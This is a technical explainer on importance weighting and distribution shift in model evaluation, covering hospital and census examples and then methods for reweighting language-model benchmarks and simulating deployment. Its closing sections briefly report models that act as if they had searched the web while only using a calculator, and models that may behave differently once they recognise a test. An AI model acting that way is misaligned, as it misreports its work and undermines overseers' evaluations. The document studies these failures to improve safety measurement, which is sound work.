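The problem is important for images and text, where testers often compute weights from embeddings, the lists of numbers that a neural network produces from an input. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, studied networks that classify land use in satellite images, with images from before 2013 as the source and from 2016 onwards as the target. One network was trained with DANN, a method that favours features whose source and target distributions are hard to tell apart. This reduced the loss due to shifted features, but the relation between features and labels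 changed much more than in an ordinary network, and accuracy on the target was no better. A tester who computed weights from such features would get weights all close to 1 and predict almost no drop in accuracy.

### Dividing a drop in performance

With some labelled target data, a tester can estimate how much of a drop comes from the inputs and how much from the changed relation. Write $r_S(x)$ and $r_T(x)$ for the model's expected loss on input $x$ in each population. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, start from the split

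$$R_T-R_S=\big(\mathbb{E}_T[r_S(x)]-R_S\big)+\mathbb{E}_T\big[r_T(x)-r_S(x)\big].$$

The first term is the change that exact weighting predicts, and the second is the error in that prediction. The model's error rises by 14.5 points at the new hospital, 7.5 from the older population and 7 from the changed relation between inputs and labels.

This split depends on the order of the changes. If the relation changes first, while the source still has few older patients, that change adds only 2 points, and the new age mix then adds 12.5. Computing the split also requires $r_S(x)$ for every target input. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) notes that the size of a change in $p(y\mid x)$ is undefined where the source has no inputs, since the source relation could be anything there.

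Cai and colleagues avoid that problem by comparing the two relations on a shared distribution, which is concentrated on inputs common in both populations:

$$s(x)\propto\frac{p_S(x)\,p_T(x)}{p_S(x)+p_T(x)}.$$

They estimate the shared input distribution by weighting each source example by a classifier's probability that it came from the target, and each target example by the probability that it came from the source. Unlike density ratios, these weights can't become extremely large. The drop has three parts: moving from the source inputs to the shared ones, changing the relation between inputs and labels, and moving from the shared inputs to the target's. In the hospital example, 42% of patients in the shared distribution are 65 or over, and the three parts are 3.2, 4.2 and 7.1 points.

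| Way of dividing the 14.5 points | Changed inputs | Changed relation | Share due to relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs change first | 7.5 | 7.0 | 48% |
| Relation changes first | 12.5 | 2.0 | 14% |
| Shared distribution | 10.3 | 4.2 | 29% |

All three are correct arithmetic for the same two hospitals, so a reported share is meaningful only together with the method that produced it.

Cai and colleagues checked their method on a shift with a known cause. They trained a model to predict employment in West Virginia, leaving education out of the inputs, then applied it in Maryland, where people tend to be more educated. Accuracy fell from 70% to 61%, and the method attributed much of the drop to a change in the relation between inputs and labels. A new model that included education was 70% accurate in Maryland.

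Singh and colleagues use their split to search for subgroups in which either kind of change does serious harm. They applied it to a model that predicts hospital readmission, whose accuracy fell by 6.1 points between an academic hospital and a safety-net hospital. The number of emergency visits best explained both kinds of change, but the two hospitals had extracted this number from their records differently. After Singh and colleagues corrected the discrepancy, the shift in inputs no longer caused a significant drop in accuracy in any subgroup. A tester who weighted by the recorded number without this correction would have matched the hospitals on a variable that they measured differently.

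### How often real shifts meet the assumption

The largest study of this question found that changed relations caused most of the large drops it examined. In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues introduce WhyShift, a benchmark of tabular data from the US census and from traffic records. They trained more than 86,000 configurations of 22 methods and used the shared-distribution method to divide the drops of a standard tree-based model. Among 169 source–target pairs in which accuracy fell by more than 8 points, 87% owed over half of the drop to a changed relation. (The paper's introduction puts the figure at 80%.) Seven pairs, chosen to represent a range of shifts, show how much the share varies:

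| Prediction | Source and target | Drop in accuracy | Share due to changed relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi ride over 30 minutes | New York to Bogotá | 16.1 points | 100% |
| Income over $50,000 | California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% |
| Recent change of address | Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% |
| Public health insurance | Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% |
| Severe traffic accident | California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% |
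| Public health insurance | New York, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% |
| Income over $50,000 | Younger to older Californians | 11.2 | 0% |

Liu and colleagues made the synthetic shift in the last row by resampling on age, so the right answer there is 0%, and the row is a useful check on the method.

The changed relations also made it harder to choose between models. In the last two rows, accuracy on the source explained 75% and 84% of the variation in accuracy on the target across model configurations. In the other five rows, it explained 4% to 51%.

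Liu and colleagues suspect that missing variables cause most of these changes. For the move from California to Puerto Rico, they added each person's English proficiency from the census database, and the drop shrank from 10.3 points to 2.1. The same variable made no significant difference for a move from California to South Dakota, so no single list of inputs will make covariate shift hold for every target.

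The 87% figure counts only large drops, so it leaves out shifts that did little harm, and many of the pairs come from the same few prediction tasks. It therefore doesn't mean that the assumption fails in 87% of deployments. An expanded version, *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023; revised August 2025), covers 172 pairs from eight datasets and again finds that a change in the relation between inputs and labels is the most common kind of shift.

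Images and text may meet the assumption more often than tables do. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024), which tests methods on 7,650 shifts between places, argues that people label the same picture consistently, whereas tables leave out variables that affect the outcome. The satellite experiment gives this some support, since shifted features accounted for most of the ordinary network's drop. *Separating Covariate Shift from Mechanism Change with Two Discriminators* (2026) measures how much an example's label helps to identify its population once the inputs are known. On CIFAR-10H, a set of small photographs labeled by many people, the method detected a deliberate corruption of 10% of the labels but no difference between real groups of annotators. The groups may still differ by less than the method can detect.

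### Evidence from replicated experiments

Social scientists have tested the assumption by repeating the same experiments in many places. In *Beyond Reweighting*, Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler (2024) analysed 680 studies of 25 hypotheses at 65 sites, from two projects in which laboratories followed common protocols. For each pair of sites, they took the full data from one site and, from the other, only participants' characteristics such as age, gender, education and political views. They adjusted the first site's result for the difference in participants, then checked whether a 95% prediction interval contained the second site's result.

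The intervals contained the second site's result too rarely, and adjusting didn't reliably bring the estimates closer to it. For some hypotheses, the adjusted intervals did worse than intervals that assumed no shift. These failures occurred even though the laboratories were trying to keep everything else the same. Jin and colleagues also cite an analysis of welfare-to-work experiments in which differences in participants explained less than 10% of the differences between sites. These studies estimate treatment effects rather than a model's error, but the adjustment relies on the same kind of assumption.

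### What weighting still measures

A defender of weighting can accept all of this and reply that the weighted score still isolates the part of a drop that is due to the inputs. At the new hospital, 15.5% is the correct figure for what the error would be if only the age mix changed. The older population alone would nearly double the error, and the hospital can know this before it has any labels.

That part of the drop also has its own remedies. Cai and colleagues trained an employment model on data with too many people aged 25 or under, and it was 69% accurate on the general population. Weighting the training data raised its accuracy to 80%. When the training data contained nobody over 25, they needed new data from older people, which raised accuracy from 66% to 73%.

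The defence has limits. The weighted score isn't a lower bound on the error, because a changed relation can lower the error. If the model erred on only 10% of older patients at the new hospital, the true error would be 8.5%, and weighting would overstate it by 7 points. A tester can also mistake wrong weights for a changed relation. One who underestimated the older patients' weight by a fifth, and so predicted 12.7%, would attribute 9.8 points of error to the changed relation instead of 7.

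Jin and colleagues mention another multi-site project in which adjusted estimates were right on average across sites. They respond that errors can cancel across many sites and still be large at each one. A correct average may be enough for a research programme but not for a hospital, which needs to know its own error rate.

### Labelling a small target sample

A random sample of labelled target examples estimates the target risk without any assumption about the shift, and the sample can be small. With the changed relation, the weighted score from 1,000 source patients has a typical error of 7.3 points, nearly all of it bias. A plain average over 33 labelled patients from the new hospital does equally well. If the relation hadn't changed, the tester would need about 325 labelled patients to match the weighted score.

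Detecting the change takes more labels. At the usual 5% significance level, comparing the weighted prediction with 100 random target patients would detect the 7-point gap only about a third of the time, and with 300 patients about 60% of the time. If the 100 labelled patients were all older and were compared with the older source patients, the chance would be nearly half, because the whole change is in that group. *A unified framework for dataset shift diagnostics* (2022) provides significance tests for each kind of shift and measures the shifts in a comparable way, so a tester can see which is largest.

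Labels from the right region can also improve a model. Liu and colleagues compared the income models for California and Puerto Rico and found that their predictions differed most among college-educated people in jobs such as management and education. Adding 250 labelled Puerto Ricans from such a region to the training data improved accuracy more than adding 250 chosen at random. However, they first needed labelled data from Puerto Rico to find the region.

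Lu and colleagues consider labelled target data essential when the inputs and their relation to the labels may both change freely. With such data, the tester can in principle weight by the ratio of the joint densities, $p_T(x,y)/p_S(x,y)$. If labels are too expensive to collect for the whole target, the tester can make a narrower claim. In *proxymate*, a software package from Meta, Darmon, Sinha and colleagues (2026) include checks on whether weighting can correct a labelled sample. When the gap is too severe, they recommend targeted labelling, a sensitivity analysis or a narrower target population.

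### Bounding the change

A sensitivity analysis shows how wrong the prediction could be if $p(y\mid x)$ changed by a limited amount. One simple version lets the odds of an error in each group rise or fall by a factor of up to $\Gamma$. With $\Gamma=2$, the error rate could be anywhere from 2.6% to 9.5% for younger patients and from 11.1% to 33.3% for older ones. The target error then lies between 8.5% and 26.2%.

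The tester can also start from the largest acceptable error and calculate how large a change in the odds would exceed it. If the hospital's limit is 20%, a factor of 1.38 is enough. In the example, the true factor for older patients is 1.71. Unlabelled data don't help in choosing $\Gamma$, but doctors may be able to judge whether a 38% change in the odds is plausible, and results from earlier hospitals show how large such changes have been.

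Jin and colleagues suggest estimating the limit from the shift in the inputs. They measured that shift by the difference in each characteristic's average between two sites, divided by its standard deviation and combined across characteristics as a root mean square. They measured the change in relation by its effect on the result, divided by the standard deviation of the part that the characteristics don't explain. On these scales, the change in relation was usually smaller than the shift in inputs. This gives the interval

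$$\hat R_T\pm t_X\,\hat s,$$

where $t_X$ is the measured shift in inputs and $\hat s$ is the unexplained standard deviation in the source. In the replication projects, such intervals contained the second site's result about 95% of the time for most hypotheses. Intervals based on the worst possible change also did so but were much wider.

The interval for the new hospital is too wide to be useful. The share of older patients rises from 20% to 70%, so $t_X$ is 1.25, $\hat s$ is 26 points, and the interval runs from 0% to 49%. For a hospital with 25% older patients, the prediction would be 8.8%, give or take 3.3 points.

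The pattern may not hold outside settings like the replication projects. Jin and colleagues explain it with a model in which many small, random influences disturb observed and unobserved characteristics alike. They don't expect it to apply when one site recruits students and another recruits middle-aged people. A hospital that admits only emergencies would be a similar exception, because that policy could change patients' unobserved characteristics much more than their ages.

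### Weighting by label

When label shift is the better assumption, the tester can weight each source example by $p_T(y)/p_S(y)$ instead of $p_T(x)/p_S(x)$. Label shift is often plausible in diagnosis, where a disease causes the symptoms and its frequency varies. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026), on detecting early oesophageal cancer, lists seasons and patient selection among the reasons disease frequency differs between development and use.

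The target's label frequencies are unknown, but the tester can estimate them from the model's outputs by correcting for its error rates. The flu model flags 90% of visitors with flu and 10% of those without, so if it flags 26% of this month's visitors, the share with flu is (26% − 10%)/(90% − 10%) = 20%. Each source visitor with flu then gets a weight of 0.20/0.02 = 10 and each of the others a weight of 0.80/0.98 = 0.82, and the weighted error is 10%. Under label shift, the distribution of inputs for each label stays the same, so the distribution of flags for each label does too. The tester can therefore use the flags alone, without estimating a density ratio for the full records.

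Unlabelled data can sometimes rule out label shift. Suppose that in the source, 80% of visitors with flu and 20% of the others have a cough. If we know that 20% of the target's visitors have flu, then under label shift 32% of them all should have a cough. If 60% do, the rate of coughing among people with flu, or among those without it, must have changed. Unlabelled data can't rule out covariate shift in this way as long as the source covers the target's inputs, because covariate shift allows any mix of those inputs.

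## Reweighting benchmarks for language models

For a language model, the input $x$ is a prompt, meaning the text the model responds to, including any earlier conversation. A benchmark is a fixed set of prompts with a way of scoring the responses. The label $y$ is whatever the scorer needs to tell a good response from a bad one. It can be a reference answer, a suite of tests for code, or the verdict of a person or of a second language model acting as judge. A language model can respond differently each time, so the risk averages over responses $c$ as well as prompts:

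$$R_T=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_T}\,\mathbb{E}_{c\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[1-s(x,c)\big],$$

where $\pi$ is the model and $s$ is the expected score of a response, between 0 and 1. To predict the result on a new benchmark, a tester multiplies each known score on an old one by $w(x)$.

Covariate shift now requires that the same response to the same prompt earn the same score, on average, in both benchmarks. Suppose both include a prompt for a function that reads dates, but only the new one tests the function on leap years. The same code could pass in one and fail in the other, and no weight based on the prompt would correct for that. Anything outside the prompt that affects the response, such as the tools available to the model, must also stay the same.

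### Why text makes the ratio hard to estimate

Two benchmarks rarely share a prompt, so nobody can estimate the ratio by counting prompts. A language model can assign a probability to a whole text, but it does so by multiplying one probability per token (a word or part of a word), so small errors compound.

Testers therefore usually replace each prompt with an embedding. Embeddings make prompts comparable but still have hundreds of dimensions. If an embedding had 768 independent coordinates and the new benchmark shifted each coordinate's mean by a tenth of a standard deviation, $\mathbb{E}_S[w^2]$ would be $e^{7.68}$, or about 2,200. An old benchmark of 1,140 prompts would then have an effective sample size of less than one. Real embedding coordinates are correlated, so the loss is usually smaller, but it can still be severe.

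An embedding can also lose what makes a prompt difficult. "Sort this list" and "sort this list without using extra memory" are similar texts, but a model may be able to do only the first. If the new benchmark contains more of the harder version and the embedding barely separates the two, the weights will not reflect the change.

Using a classifier on the embeddings to estimate importance weights avoids estimating two densities. *Sampling Bias Compensation for Robust Evaluation of Audio Classification Systems* (2026) takes this approach for sound recordings and describes it as inherently more robust than kernel density estimation in high-dimensional embedding spaces. The weights can still be inaccurate when the two sets are far apart, which is known as the density-chasm problem.

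### Predicting scores on a new coding benchmark

Shi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Importance Sampling is All You Need*, apply weighting to coding benchmarks, whose test suites are expensive to write. Their method, BIS, predicts a model's average score on new problems that have no tests yet:

1. Run the model on an old benchmark and record its score on each problem.
2. Turn every prompt in both benchmarks into a 768-number embedding with BERT, an older language model.
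3. Fit a separate density model to each benchmark's embeddings. BIS uses an importance-weighted autoencoder, a neural network that describes each embedding by a few hidden variables and gives an estimate of its density.
4. Divide the new density by the old one at each old prompt.
5. Lower every weight above the 90th percentile to that percentile, rescale the weights to add up to 1, and take the weighted average of the old scores.

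The accuracy of the predictions depends heavily on the density model. When Shi and colleagues used mixtures of normal distributions instead, the predictions were off by about 30 points out of 100.

They tested BIS on four CodeLlama models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, and nine benchmarks. They merged eight of the benchmarks into a pool of 992 problems called Evo and used the ninth, BigCodeBench, with 1,140 problems, as the other pool. For each model, they predicted each pool from the other, which gave eight predictions on the same two pools. The main score was CodeBLEU, which measures how closely generated code resembles a reference solution.

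The abstract gives an average error of 1.1%, while the introduction gives an error "as low as 0.9%". The 1.1% is the mean of all eight errors, so it is the figure for the whole experiment. The paper never derives the 0.9%, but it matches the average error of the four predictions from BigCodeBench to Evo in one of the tables, so it probably describes the easier direction in one set of runs.

### Whether BIS beats the old average

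An error of 1.1 points is impressive only if the two pools have clearly different averages. Shi and colleagues don't list "reuse the old average" among their comparisons, but their results allow a good guess at how it would have done. Linear regression, ridge regression and a maximum-entropy model all made the same errors, and each error had the same size and the opposite sign when the two pools swapped roles. Plain reuse would produce this pattern, because the difference between two averages changes sign when they swap places. On that reading, these are the errors in points:

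| CodeLlama model | Reusing the old average | BIS, BigCodeBench to Evo | BIS, Evo to BigCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 0.5 | 1.1 | 1.9 |
| 13B | 2.2 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| 34B | 3.4 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| 70B | 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| Mean | 1.7 | 0.8 | 1.4 |

BIS has the lower average error but wins only four of the eight comparisons. It does better where the two pools differ by more than 2 points and worse where they differ by less than 1.

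The results on other measures are less encouraging. For pass@1, the share of problems that a model solves on one attempt, Shi and colleagues tested only the smallest model, and the errors were −2.2 and +2.1 points. For a score of the code's security, the errors were about −4 in one direction and +4 in the other for every model. Errors of nearly equal size and opposite sign suggest that the weights left much of the difference between the pools uncorrected.

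The advantage on CodeBLEU also depends on the clipping limit. With the four other percentiles that Shi and colleagues tried, the average error was between 2.2 and 2.8 points, probably worse than plain reuse would have been. They chose the 90th percentile after seeing these results, which a tester without scores on the new benchmark couldn't do. The error was much larger for small benchmarks, averaging about 10 points with 100 problems in each pool.

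Shi and colleagues prove that the weighted estimate is unbiased with the exact density ratio and no clipping, and they acknowledge that clipping may introduce bias. Clipping at a percentile can remove the correction altogether. Suppose databases feature in 5% of an old benchmark's problems and 50% of a new one's, and a model solves 20% of database problems and 60% of the rest. The exact weights are 10 for database problems and 0.53 for the rest, and they turn the old average of 58% into the correct 40%. But 95% of the old problems have a weight of 0.53, so clipping at the 90th percentile gives every problem that weight and returns the estimate to 58%. More data wouldn't help, because a larger benchmark with the same mix would have the same 90th percentile.

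The models are also old. CodeLlama dates from 2023, and there appear to be no published tests of BIS on newer models. Shi and colleagues chose CodeLlama to avoid models that might have trained on the benchmarks, but HumanEval, one of the nine, came out in 2021, before CodeLlama.

*You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) offers a simpler alternative, which uses scores instead of prompts to predict a model's benchmark results before anyone runs the evaluation. In one of its comparisons, a language model predicts the result from the tested model's scores on other benchmarks and the records of five similar models. Those records include the similar models' scores on the benchmark being predicted, so unlike BIS, this approach only works if the benchmark's tests already exist.

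### How real prompts drift

Benchmarks don't change as a model's users do. In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) measured how prompts shift in WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations that users agreed to share in return for free access to OpenAI's models. Their framework, LENS, groups English prompts by date, user type and location, then compares the groups using MAUVE, an embedding-based similarity score from 0 to 1.

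They then fine-tuned three base models on prompts and responses from 27 such groups, which gave 81 models. In each of 192 settings, they compared a model trained on one group's prompts with an "oracle" trained on prompts from the group used for testing. GPT-4o judged which model gave the better answer to each of 100 prompts.

| Difference between training and test prompts | MAUVE | Comparisons lost to the oracle | Comparisons won |
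|---|---|---|---|
| Random split | 0.96 | – | – |
| Time | 0.54 | 44% | 37% |
| Type of user | 0.61 | 87% | 2% |
| Location | 0.05 | 88% | 1% |

The abstract describes the result as large performance drops with a "73% average loss". This figure is the average share of comparisons lost, not a 73% fall in performance. A model can lose most comparisons by small margins.

Seegmiller and Preum found that, within each kind of shift, models tended to lose more often when the shift was larger. As the time between training and test prompts grew, for example, the prompts became less alike and the models lost more often. The pattern doesn't hold across kinds of shift. Prompts from different types of user were slightly more alike than prompts from different periods, yet the models lost about twice as often when the type of user changed. One reason may be that the oracle for a later month was also trained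 on all the earlier months, so the two models had similar training data. The win rates of 1% and 2% are surprisingly low, since a somewhat worse model should win more often than that by chance. The main results don't include a comparison between two models trained on the same kind of prompt, which would show how often the judge declares a tie when there is no shift.

LENS measures what happens when a model trains on prompts that differ from those it later receives. It doesn't test whether weighting could predict a fixed model's score on new prompts. The MAUVE scores suggest that this would be difficult in some cases. If prompts from two places overlap as little as a score of 0.05 implies, a weighted estimate would probably depend on only a few examples.

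### Methods that need less from the ratio

One way to avoid a density ratio over text is to weight by a few known properties of each prompt, as slicing functions do. Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals*, combine this with inexpensive judgements. Their method, LACE, estimates a model's accuracy at each value $z$ of a chosen property, such as difficulty. Only a few items have reliable labels, but every item has cheap signals $S$, such as a judge's score or the model's stated confidence. The estimate is

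$$\hat\theta(z)=\bar Y_{\text{lab}}(z)-\hat\beta(z)^\top\big(\bar S_{\text{lab}}(z)-\bar S_{\text{all}}(z)\big),$$

where $\bar Y_{\text{lab}}$ is the average reliable score of the labelled items, and the other two averages are the signals on the labelled items and on all items. Suppose a model solves 66% of the labelled hard problems, the judge's average score is 0.70 on those and 0.64 on all hard problems, and $\hat\beta$ is 0.8. The labelled problems were probably a little easier than the rest, so the estimate falls to 61.2%. The judge can be biased, because only the difference between its two averages matters.

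Zhang and colleagues tested LACE on eight benchmarks and three models, with 50 to 200 labels for 500 items. Its mean squared error was about 5.5 times smaller than that of an estimate from the labels alone, and LACE beat every alternative in all 72 combinations of benchmark, model and number of labels.

To predict a score in deployment, one method weights each benchmark item by the density ratio of the chosen property alone. The support for this method is only theoretical. The proof assumes that the ratio is known and bounded, and that scores and signals relate to the property in the same way on the benchmark and in deployment. The theory does not cover high-dimensional embeddings.

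*OTROPE* (Xiang, Zhang and Cai, 2026) considers a different shift, from an old model's answers to a new model's. People have rated the old answers, and the tester wants to know how they would rate the new ones. The prompts come from the same distribution, so the weight on each old answer is its probability under the new model divided by its probability under the old one. This ratio is a product with one factor per token, so for long answers it becomes as unstable as the weights for records of long processes.

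OTROPE replaces the ratio with optimal transport in an embedding space. In its exact form, each new answer's share of the weight goes to the most similar human-rated answer. In practice, Xiang and colleagues use a smoothed version that spreads the share over several similar answers. They then average a panel of judge models' ratings of the new answers and add the weighted average of the human-minus-judge differences on the human-rated answers. This has the same form as a doubly robust estimate.

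The table gives the average error in a new model's predicted win rate against other models, in percentage points:

| Benchmark and new model | Density ratio alone | Judges, unweighted correction | Judges, density-ratio correction | OTROPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and human answers | 26.3 | 10.5 | 12.9 | 7.1 |
| RewardBench 2, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 27.3 | 13.9 | 12.5 | 10.3 |
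| Chatbot Arena, GPT-4 | 41.4 | 8.6 | 8.8 | 4.9 |
| Chatbot Arena, GPT-3.5 Turbo | 27.2 | 7.5 | 6.5 | 1.0 |

Correcting the judges with density ratios was about as accurate as correcting them without weights. Using the ratios alone was far less accurate, but Xiang and colleagues don't divide that estimate by the sum of the weights, so weights near zero pull it towards zero. A self-normalised version would have been a fairer comparison. OTROPE's errors on RewardBench 2 also varied much more from run to run than the other methods' errors, with standard deviations of 5 to 8 points.

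OTROPE still needs old answers that resemble the new ones, and it assumes that similar answers lead to similar judging errors. If the new model does something the old one never did, even the most similar rated answer may be too different to predict the judging error.

### Drawing test prompts from real use

A laboratory that runs a popular chatbot can test on its users' prompts instead of reweighting a benchmark. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, June 2026) describes this approach at OpenAI. It builds on a December 2025 report by some of the same researchers about evaluating models with production data. The researchers take a random sample of recent conversations, remove everything after a chosen user message, and have the unreleased model write the next reply. A grader model then checks the replies for about 20 kinds of misbehaviour,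 and the rate of each kind in the sample is used as the forecast of its rate in deployment.

The analysis covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series. It compared the simulation with the usual alternative, a set of prompts that had caused trouble before. In 13 cases, both methods applied and the real rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of these cases, and the earlier prompts did so in 7.

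As with BIS, a harder baseline to beat is the assumption that nothing changes. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues compared their simulation's forecasts with the previous model's rates. The simulation was closer in 11 of 20 categories, but its average accuracy was no better. It did better where rates changed more, and was closer in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by at least a factor of 1.5.

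They also separated two sources of error. To measure the effect of changing prompts, they had GPT-5.4 reply to conversations from its predecessor's time and to conversations from its own, and compared the results. To measure the effect of the test environment, they compared its simulated replies to recent conversations with its real replies. The environment caused the largest errors. The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2. With a perfect environment, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. In covariate-shift terms, recent traffic left only a modest shift in $x$, and most of the error came from a changed relation between prompts and outcomes, which reweighting can't correct.

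Outsiders don't have this traffic. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, instead used about 100,000 WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024. Predicted rates for five OpenAI models correlated with the actual rates, and 95% of predictions were within a factor of about 11 of the actual rate. In the comparison by Williams and colleagues, the typical error was a factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent traffic.

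An outside tester could try to reduce that gap by weighting WildChat to match current use, for instance by topic and length, if laboratories published those shares. This wouldn't help much with the largest errors, because WildChat contains few conversations involving agentic work, where a model carries out long tasks with tools. Sheahan and Carroll found that errors were about 37 times larger in the six categories most closely tied to such work.

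Ordinary benchmarks can have even less overlap with real use. In *Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate*, Xiong, Bhargava and colleagues (2025) found that a simple classifier rated only 14.8% of 371 role-play test prompts as resembling deployment. Weighting can't add the kinds of prompt that such a set lacks. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 whether conversations were tests, it answered yes for at least 98.9% of those from each traditional evaluation, but for only about 5% of real conversations and about 5% of simulated ones. Such clear separation indicates very little overlap between the traditional evaluations and real use. A model could also behave differently on a benchmark because it recognises a test.

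Weighting still has an advantage when scoring answers correctly takes a lot of work. A grader model can check a million replies for insults, but somebody has to write tests for each new coding problem, and the problems in the old benchmark already have tests.

Importance weighting is also useful for measuring rare failures, even with full access to traffic. Williams and colleagues note that a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of 1 million. They suggest sampling suspicious prompts more often and then correcting for the resulting bias. Suppose a failure occurs once in 100,000 replies, and a filter flags 1% of prompts that account for 90% of the failures. A random test of 100,000 prompts would contain one failure on average. If half of the test prompts came from the flagged group, it would contain about 45. The weights are exact here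 because the tester sets the sampling rule. Each flagged prompt would get a weight of 0.02 and each of the others a weight of 1.98, which brings the expected estimate back to one in 100,000. The standard error would fall from 100% of the true rate to about 46%.
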